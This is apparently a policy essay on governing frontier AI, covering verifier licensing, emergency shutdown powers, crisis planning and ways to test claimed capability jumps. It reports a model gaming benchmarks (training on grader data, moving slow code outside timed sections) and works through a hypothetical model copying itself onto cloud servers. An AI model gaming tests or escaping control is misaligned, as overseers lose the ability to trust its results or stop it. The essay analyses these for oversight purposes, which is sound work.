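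One answer is to license verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. Competing organisations would develop their own testing methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe. But the AI companies would choose and hire their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to a great deal of bad debt. The bill requires verifiers to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, and requires a government watchdog to report on their independence every year. That reduces the danger, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

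Embedded evaluators may be more useful, because they can see what a company does between releases. Amodei expects them to check its practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Regulators will probably still learn more from limited access than from a published plan.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer raises a different worry, that rules create "a sort of false baseline of safety" which companies meet and never exceed. Amodei's answer is to leave liability law in place, so a careless company could still lose in court even if it followed every rule. That seems right for harms a company can afford to pay for.

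### What governments might do with the power

Thierer also thinks that officials are "far more likely" to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it. They could threaten a company that had criticised the president, or favour its competitor. That risk already exists under current law. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic relied on an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

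A carefully written statute could limit officials more than the current improvisation does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to state the reasons for an order restricting a model and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. An administration could still evade these limits by giving a different reason, such as export control, so Congress would need to prevent that too.

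These protections also make the law less precautionary, because each one helps a wrongly accused company but may slow an order against a dangerous model. To avoid delay when a matter is urgent, the bill lets the secretary act first and prove the case later. Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to four named risks and add protection against political favouritism, though it is less specific about procedure.

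Companies can abuse power as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the direction of the leading company. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. If he means it, he and Karpf agree that elected governments should have the final say.

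### What they ask for

Supporters of binding rules need researchers to develop tests that a model can't recognise as tests, and to work out what result should block a release. Supporters of pacing want more researchers to work on safety instead of capability. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others, including some who lead its capability work. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to stop working towards superintelligence altogether.

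Investors would have to accept that a finished model may not go on sale. A company relying on its next release to pay for computing power it has already ordered would be in trouble if an agency extended a 90-day wait, so its debts would matter more to investors than its benchmark ranking. A ban on superintelligence would do the most harm to companies whose share prices reflect an expectation that somebody will build it.

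Governments have to pass laws, hire people who understand the models, and legally allow companies to agree on limits. Slowing development also requires talks with China, and halting it would require a treaty with far stronger inspections. President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and could veto a bill even after Democrats take control of Congress in January. States can act without him, as California, New York and Illinois did, unless a federal law takes that power away.

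## The case for preparing now and deciding later

Anyone who wants to speed up AI, slow it down or ban it has to guess what the next models will be able to do. Some people think nobody can guess this well enough to base policy on it. They want policymakers to start now by gathering information, hiring experts and securing legal powers that would be useful in many possible futures, then choose stricter or looser rules once they know more. This approach is called optionality. It suits what planners call deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on how likely the important outcomes are.

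Britain's experience with covid-19 shows why a good forecast may not be enough. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the country's official risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did arrive, but people without symptoms could spread it, and the preparations had not allowed for that.

### What Winter and Bullock would have governments buy

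The legal scholars Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach "radical optionality". In April 2026 they based it on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions that could provide this oversight take years to build.

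The case for preparing now depends on the assumption that preparation takes a long time. If a government could recruit a team of AI experts and set up a secure testing laboratory in a week, it could wait until it needed them.

Winter and Bullock would start by having AI companies report to the government. A rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department their safety test results and security details every few months. It lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock want a similar rule, followed by outside audits. They also want federal protection for whistleblowers who report a danger that breaks no law. It would probably have been legal for a company to release a model like Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning, so an employee who objected would have had no violation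 to report.

Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require and to keep a reserve corps of industry specialists who could advise in an emergency. They also want governments to fund model testing and standards for protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as the United States gives its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

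Some preparations are legal, such as letting a regulator update the thresholds in a law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, a regulator with the power to lower the threshold could have done so fairly quickly, while the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill. The AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress also has a $100 million threshold, so it could become outdated in the same way.

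The plan's budget is radical. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of money on such measures, even with a 95% chance that a given one achieves nothing, because the remaining 5% could affect the most important invention in history. That reasoning is too permissive, since it would also justify a licensing agency or a moratorium. They avoid this conclusion by treating harm to innovation separately from taxpayer spending, and by choosing measures they think barely burden companies. An occasional email is surely a small burden. But political effort is scarcer than money. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and a whistleblower bill has to compete with every other bill for one of so few places.

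### Five tests for a low-regret measure

A low-regret measure is one that a government would not much mind having taken, whichever future arrives. IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank that examined the July employees' letter on pacing. It found decent evidence that companies are automating their own research, but much less about how dangerous this would be. It therefore proposed five tests for anything governments do in the meantime. A measure should:

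1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared automation never happens;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP lists 23 measures in seven areas. One from each gives an idea of the range.

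| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Congress requires companies to disclose the documents that set out how their models should behave |
| Government expertise | Congress gives CAISI at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | CAISI writes guidelines that link levels of risk to responses |
| Verification | A public-private consortium runs prize contests for ways to check how a data centre uses its chips |
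| Resilience | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spends $80 million a year on genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens early |
| Extending the American lead | Congress and the Commerce Department close gaps in export controls on AI chips |
| International cooperation | The government uses its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability |

The disease-detection network passes easily, because it would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. The value of verification technology lies more in the choices it would give governments later. If the United States and China wanted to limit AI research today, they would probably have to rely on intrusive inspections or close data centres altogether. A device that recorded a data centre's power use might reveal what kind of work its chips were doing without exposing trade secrets. IFP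 proposes a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such technology. Until it exists, a narrow agreement with China isn't really an option.

Measures to extend the American lead fit the five tests least well. Chip controls reduce American companies' sales and could harm the talks with China that IFP also wants. Its proposal to supply more electricity to data centres would speed up the research whose risks it hopes to manage. IFP argues that a longer lead gives the United States more time to deal with those risks. That may be true, but it assumes that the country would spend the extra time on safety, and this approach was meant to avoid relying on such forecasts.

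### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a stated measure if a stated capability or danger appears. A company might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, defenders will get it three months before the public. Nobody has to predict when this will happen, so people who expect it next year and people who think it never will can both sign. The second group should find it easy to agree, since they don't expect to have to act on the promise. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments write some regulations the same way, to take effect only once a trigger condition has occurred.

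AI companies have mostly written their own thresholds for adding safeguards. Suppose that one company promises extra safeguards once a model can help a biology student make a dangerous virus, while a competitor waits until a model can help an experienced virologist. If both build a model that can help the student but not the virologist, only the first company has to pay for safeguards, and it may lose customers to the second. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Since February, Anthropic's safety policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. This protects the company from being undercut, but if every company adopted the same condition, none of them would have to slow down first.

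Common thresholds would help, and the CAISI guidelines in IFP's list are an attempt to produce them. But governments may struggle to agree on thresholds. In climate negotiations, uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies has made it harder for countries to act together.

A company's commitment also covers only its own actions. If a model escapes, the company can shut down its own servers, but someone else has to deal with the copies elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues set out to list the capabilities a government would need.

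### Planning around capabilities

American defence and emergency planners have used capability-based planning for decades. They ask what the government must be able to do in many kinds of emergency, and put less weight on which emergency is most likely. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI crises in three steps.

They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only scenarios that come easily to mind, they vary each class along three axes with two settings each, giving eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves the important step. If several scenarios fit one combination, they take the most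 severe. American planners in the 2000s had no such system, and 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they drew up. A different team would choose different axes, but stating the axes lets readers see which choices were made.

The next step is to rate each government capability against every scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment". The rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Is the capability needed in this scenario? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? The rater then scores the capability from 1 to 3 for both effectiveness and side effects. A 3 for side effects means severe harm to other people or harm that lasts for years.

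Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability qualifies in a scenario if it is needed, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2. "Decisive-only" raises the required effectiveness to 3. "Do-no-harm" requires effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of 1. "Load-bearing" requires effectiveness of at least 2 and no substitute for the capability, and "worst-case" adds that the scenario must threaten human extinction. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it qualifies.

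### One scenario worked through

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose it uses one provider on the first day and a dozen by the third, and that it could cause a global catastrophe but not extinction. The ratings below are invented to show how the method works.

| Capability | Could be improvised? | Response fails without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects | Rules it satisfies |
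|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cloud providers to cut the model off | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | No-regret, decisive-only, load-bearing |
| Put one agency in charge | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | No-regret, do-no-harm, load-bearing |
| Help victims restore their systems | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | No-regret, do-no-harm |
| Shut down every large data centre in the country | No | No | 3 | 3 | None |

The rater judges each capability at the earliest point when the government needs it, would know to use it and could reach the target. For the cut-off order, that is the first day, assuming the company has reported the escape. The rater then asks whether officials could improvise the order before the third day, when it would work much less well. They probably couldn't if they first had to find a law that allowed it and a telephone number for the provider, so this is a capability to acquire in advance.

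Shutting down every data centre would also stop the model, but the damage disqualifies that option here. The load-bearing and worst-case rules don't limit side effects, so the power to do it would qualify under either rule if the copies had spread so far that no narrower measure could work. A government that follows either rule should separately check how else it might use the powers it acquires.

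### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues treat their results as tentative, and readers should too, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating itself. Rating the full grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would require thousands of judgements from several raters.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If a larger panel of experts found the same, a government could start with these two capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. Under the decisive-only rule, though, mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

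Coordination may rank high partly because of how the team rated it. When rating a capability, the team assumed that any others it hands off to were already in place. A lead agency looks much more useful if it can rely on a working power to cut off computers than if it can only hold meetings.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. This weakens the case for low-regret measures, because the cheap early steps may achieve little by themselves. They make most sense as the start of a program the government intends to finish.

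The pilot also suggests starting with loss of control. The raters thought a government could not improvise 62% of what it would need for that, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where it already has agencies and experience.

### Plateaus and the next leap

Governments find it easiest to postpone such purchases when AI seems to have stalled. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that this is when postponing is most dangerous. During a plateau, politicians relax, companies press for looser rules to restart growth, and people who warned of rapid progress seem to have raised a false alarm.

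During a plateau, the conditions for the next jump in capability can keep building. Chips become cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI research, so a new method can use far more computing power when it arrives. Leicht asks readers to imagine that today's language models had been invented when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient. They would have improved much faster, and legislators would have had much less time to react. AI use also spreads during a plateau. Early chatbots made mistakes when hardly anyone depended on them, but a model that arrives after a plateau would go straight into offices and phones that already use AI. It might also fail in unfamiliar ways if it uses a new method.

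AI has not had a real plateau since Leicht wrote this, so the claim about explosive catch-up remains untested. The claim about complacency has been partly tested. Many people wrongly concluded after GPT-5 that progress was stalling, so apparently people can become complacent without a plateau.

Leicht argues that advocates should stop predicting that the next model will be dangerous, because each failed prediction makes the next warning less credible. Leicht also argues that governments should train and equip their regulators, since a competent office can respond whether AI progress stalls or surges, while a rule written for one kind of AI may fit neither case.

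### The lattice results of November 2026

Cryptographers are a rare example of people who had prepared for a surprise. Browsers, banks and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common systems, such as RSA. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published three in August 2024. Two rely on structured lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. These lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, with an algebraic pattern that makes them efficient to use. The third replacement, SLH-DSA, also produces signatures but uses different mathematics.

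On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. One contained a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in structured lattices. An independent researcher who had read that paper before publication told NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

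The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day. Several members had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each component of the lattice. For very large n, that is far less than cryptographers had believed an attack would need. But at ordinary sizes, the running time depends heavily on the multiple. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. If the logarithm is to base 2 and the multiple is 1, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which is feasible for large ordinary computers. If the multiple is 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would fall far short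 of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards.

The panel expected the attack to improve but still recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them quickly replace any one scheme. NIST (2025) had published guidance on such replacement, which it calls crypto agility, almost a year earlier.

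On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical systems. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Besides the lattice papers, a disclosure from the day before explains part of this urgency. US security agencies had revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. British officials said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published results, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

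Organisations that had already switched got different advice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told them to do nothing for now, because the new attack doesn't expose data, but a mistake made while changing keys or algorithms in a hurry might. The two recommendations are compatible, and both were possible only because the replacements already existed. There would have been no switch to accelerate if the search for replacements had begun that week.

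The preparation had already helped once in 2026. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), Anthropic reported in July that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still reviewing, and HAWK's designers later withdrew it. A weakness is much easier to deal with in a candidate scheme than in software on a billion phones.

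Other parts of the response were improvised. The panel's website attracted public attention only the day before the papers appeared, when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to it and set off more speculation. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had by then circulated for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and why people like him had to reassure the public. The 2024 replacement standards include an alternative to lattices for signatures but none for agreeing on keys, which is one reason the panel wants NIST to standardise more schemes.

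It was also an easy test, because a cooperative company found the attack, told the experts first, and had nothing that could harm anyone yet. But it supports Winter and Bullock's assumption about institutions, since the experts wrote their assessment within two weeks, whereas the standards took eight years.

### When preparation becomes an excuse

Politicians who would rather do nothing about AI and companies that want to avoid rules can also call for more expertise and further study. The easiest way to tell whether they are preparing or delaying is to check whether the work has been funded. Winter and Bullock note that nearly everyone claims to support better testing of AI models, while the US bills that would establish it have had no serious chance of passing. A government that says it wants to keep its options open but leaves CAISI short of staff will have fewer options next year.

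Dario Amodei's objection, that keeping options open was no longer enough, is harder to answer. He raised it in June 2026, when he proposed compulsory tests and a power to block releases.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but they give no test for when that happens. Mengesha and colleagues don't either, and they list this among their method's limitations. Without a test, there will always be a reason to wait for more information. Amodei could be right that that point has come, and supporters of optionality would have no agreed way to find out.

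The two sides agree more about what to do than about when to do it. Amodei's tests would need examiners, secure laboratories and officials who understand the results, all of which Winter and Bullock want governments to acquire first. They disagree about emergency powers. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader ones off their list because a government could use them to punish its opponents. But officials who lack a suitable power may stretch a law meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June. A narrow shutdown power, passed now but dormant until a stated trigger, would be consistent with optionality and would address much of Amodei's complaint. People dispute the numbers that determine whether waiting for the trigger would be worse than acting at once.

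### What preparation asks of people

Researchers would build tools that governments may never use, such as devices for checking what a data centre is doing. Some would have to rate capabilities on expert panels, which is slow work that earns little recognition. The cryptographers' panel also wants AI companies to publish failed attacks and how much effort went into them, because a scheme deserves more trust if it has survived a serious attempt to break it.

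The position is less useful to investors. Past a certain threshold, IFP's guidelines would shift staff and computing power from automated AI research to safety work and wider use of existing models. An investor who takes this seriously would favour companies that could sustain themselves for a while with the models they already have. Leicht's argument also gives investors a reason not to treat a disappointing year as conclusive.

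Governments would pay for most of this preparation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two low-cost steps, which are naming in advance the institution that leads in each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts officials already have at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the covid-19 pandemic, officials built such networks after the crisis had begun. Governments would also have to revisit their scenarios at agreed points. The American list of scenarios from the 2000s, which included 12 terrorist attacks, continued to shape the country's preparations long after the threats had changed.

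## How to tell whether an announced jump is real

An if-then commitment is only useful if people can agree that the "if" has happened. When a company announces a capability jump, its model may have improved much more than expected, or the company may have graded the model generously, tested it on questions that were in its training data, or given it more computing power than earlier models got. Observers can check these other explanations one at a time.

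### Six checks

The first thing to find out is who measured the gain. Developers choose which tests to report and often grade them too. Anthropic had three AI models grade Mythos Preview's proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two of the three were its own. It pointed out the possible bias, and added that the third judge, made by Google, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions. Outside testers have ties to the companies as well. METR lives mainly on private philanthropy, but AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

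Testers also decide what counts as success. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, counts a software change as successful if it passes a set of automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by recent AI agents.

A model may also have seen the questions during training. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview without web access or time to think, it still answered 24% of the questions correctly. Some of its longer answers showed real deduction, so Anthropic treated the 15% figure for short answers as a better upper limit on memorisation. Testers can avoid this problem by rewriting questions so that the right answer changes, or by using questions written after the model's training data ends, such as those from the 2026 Olympiad. Anthropic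 left one image benchmark out of its report because a large share of the images had been in the training data.

Sometimes a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained a forecasting program on it. In another task, which rewarded fast code, it moved the slow calculations outside the timed section. Anthropic threw those runs out, but a less careful tester might have reported both results as records.

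The third check is how much computing power the model was allowed to use. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets computer tasks with a time limit, and Mythos Preview scored 82% on it. When Anthropic corrected some faulty tasks and raised the limit to four hours, the same model scored 92%. A company that compared the second figure with a rival's score under the original conditions would credit its model with ten points that came from changes to the test.

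The fourth check is whether a cheap model from last year can do the same thing. If it can, the announcement describes an old capability that few people had noticed. This check is easy to get wrong, because the cheap model has to do the whole task with no more help than the new one had.

The next step is to check whether the result departs from the trend, which requires knowing how noisy the measurements are. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours, twice the previous leader's figure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66, and the low end is below the previous leader's score. The latest model on a chart can also look like a turning point because nothing comes after it. Anthropic checked for this by recalculating its capability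 index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time.

The last check is whether later releases confirm the gain. This takes months, but it is worth doing because first impressions can be wrong, even inside the company that built the model. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some of Anthropic's staff reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind.

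### How far one surprising result should move anyone

Suppose one release in ten marks a trend break, and a result as surprising as the one just announced has a 50% chance of appearing if there is a break and a 5% chance if there isn't. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 mark a break and produce 50 surprising results, while the other 900 produce 45. So 50 of the 95 surprising results, or about 53%, come from a break.

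That is a large rise from 10%, but it still leaves an observer almost completely unsure, and the next releases matter more. Suppose a later model has an 80% chance of landing on the faster trend if the break is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. One model on the faster trend raises the probability of a real break from 53% to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. If both fall back to the old trend instead, the probability drops to 22% and then to about 6%. These figures assume that each release is separate evidence, and a cheaper version of the same model would add much less.

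The answer also depends heavily on where the observer started.

| Chance of a break beforehand | After one surprising result | If the next release is on the faster trend | If the next release falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 29% | 2% |
| 5% | 34% | 68% | 12% |
| 10% | 53% | 82% | 22% |
| 25% | 77% | 93% | 45% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 71% |

A sceptic who starts at 1% and an enthusiast who starts at 50% can accept the same result and still be 82 percentage points apart, without either making an arithmetic mistake. In Epoch AI's table, 18 models set a new record between March 2023 and June 2026, but only one break in that period is well established, the arrival of reasoning models. That suggests a starting figure of about 5%, though someone who thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development could defend a higher one.

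Most of the checks test whether the chance of a surprising result without a break is really as low as 5%. Suppose a company runs 20 benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of producing such a result by luck, and publicises the best one. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance of at least one lucky result is 64%. A real break would almost certainly produce a surprising result too, so the announcement is only weak evidence of a break and raises its probability from 10% to about 15%.

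### The objections to Mythos Preview

The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus gave three reasons to think the announcement was overblown: Anthropic had tested the model on a weakened target, cheaper models could do a fair amount of the same work, and the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier also doubted that the evidence showed a step change and said that many smaller models were just as capable.

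The weakened target was the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave each model a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and asked it to turn one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes a widely repeated comparison from this test, in which Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 1%.

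Marcus was right that this is a long way from breaking into someone's computer. Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. But both models were tested without a sandbox, so its absence can't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6. A better objection is that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic had noticed this and repeated the test without those flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably.

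The objection about smaller models was stronger. AISLE, a security start-up with its own product to sell, found that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In one experiment, all eight models spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for decades. But AISLE acknowledged in its report that it had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty code among everything else, and AISLE's result doesn't show that the smaller models could do that.

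Better evidence for the same objection comes from curl, heavily checked software that transfers data over the internet. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools to look for flaws before Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI reports that the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This advantage saves people a lot of checking, but it is a smaller gain than most readers would have inferred from the announcement.

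Marcus's third objection depends on how progress is measured. Newport also considered the model an incremental improvement, because it scored 83.1% on a security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. But that difference means the model failed about half as often. There is also little room for higher scores, since about 5% of the benchmark's tasks are too vaguely described to be solved reliably.

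Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. On the same measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that people who reported that the two models were equally good had often used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

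### What Britain's testers found

In April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to promote, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do at all before April 2025. The more informative test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

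Outside testing therefore supported Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, but the tests had limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its results were still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). The AI Security Institute said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Marcus had made a similar but stronger criticism about Firefox.

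In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to do. Whether a rival has matched Mythos Preview therefore depends on which version it is compared with. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the April version but half as many as the newer one.

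The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend comfortably. The two models came from different companies, so the gain is hard to attribute to one company tuning its model for one kind of test.

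It is unclear how far the two models beat the earlier trend, because the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. The institute would not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

### Whether progress stayed faster

Progress on Epoch AI's general index looked ordinary over the next few months. In June, Fable 5 scored less than a point above the trend since GPT-5. In late July, Opus 5 scored 161.6, below the trend value of about 163.5. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

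The technologist Ramez Naam had offered an explanation in April, when Anthropic's own index bent upward. In Mowshowitz's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because Anthropic had been well behind OpenAI and was now narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful, but Epoch AI's later figures fit it fairly well. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind, a gap of nearly five months at the usual pace. Ten months later, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best. A company that is catching up improves faster than the industry, even if the industry's pace hasn't changed.

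The two indices also measure somewhat different things. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long, many-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. A real gain in coding could therefore steepen the trend in Anthropic's index while barely changing Epoch AI's.

METR's November investigation at Anthropic is the strongest evidence that faster progress lasted. METR estimated the recent pace at about 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data on unreleased models rule out a single step up with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. Data on public models alone would leave that possibility open. However, Anthropic redacted part of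 METR's report.

An observer who started at 10% in the invented example would have been near even odds in April, less confident after the June and July scores, and more confident again in November. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up for good, most clearly in coding. The evidence for a lasting speed-up across the whole industry was weak until the autumn.

### When a computer can check the result

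In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean's community announced that it had certified all 17 million lines of Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof within a day.

Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, because a small program at the core of Lean accepts a line only if it follows from the basic rules of mathematics or from lines already accepted. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to write in Lean, and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the whole process. Claude also can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one before.

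This settles whether the theorem is true, but not what Claude could have done alone. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof also doesn't show how much computing power the work took or how many other problems the same method failed on. To identify a trend, observers need the success rate on a list of problems chosen in advance and the computing power used for each attempt.

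OpenAI has done something close to this in private, testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the groundbreaking results began once the company moved to a better base model, by which he means one that predicted text more accurately. In November, OpenAI published its record of that accuracy.

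### OpenAI's pretraining loss

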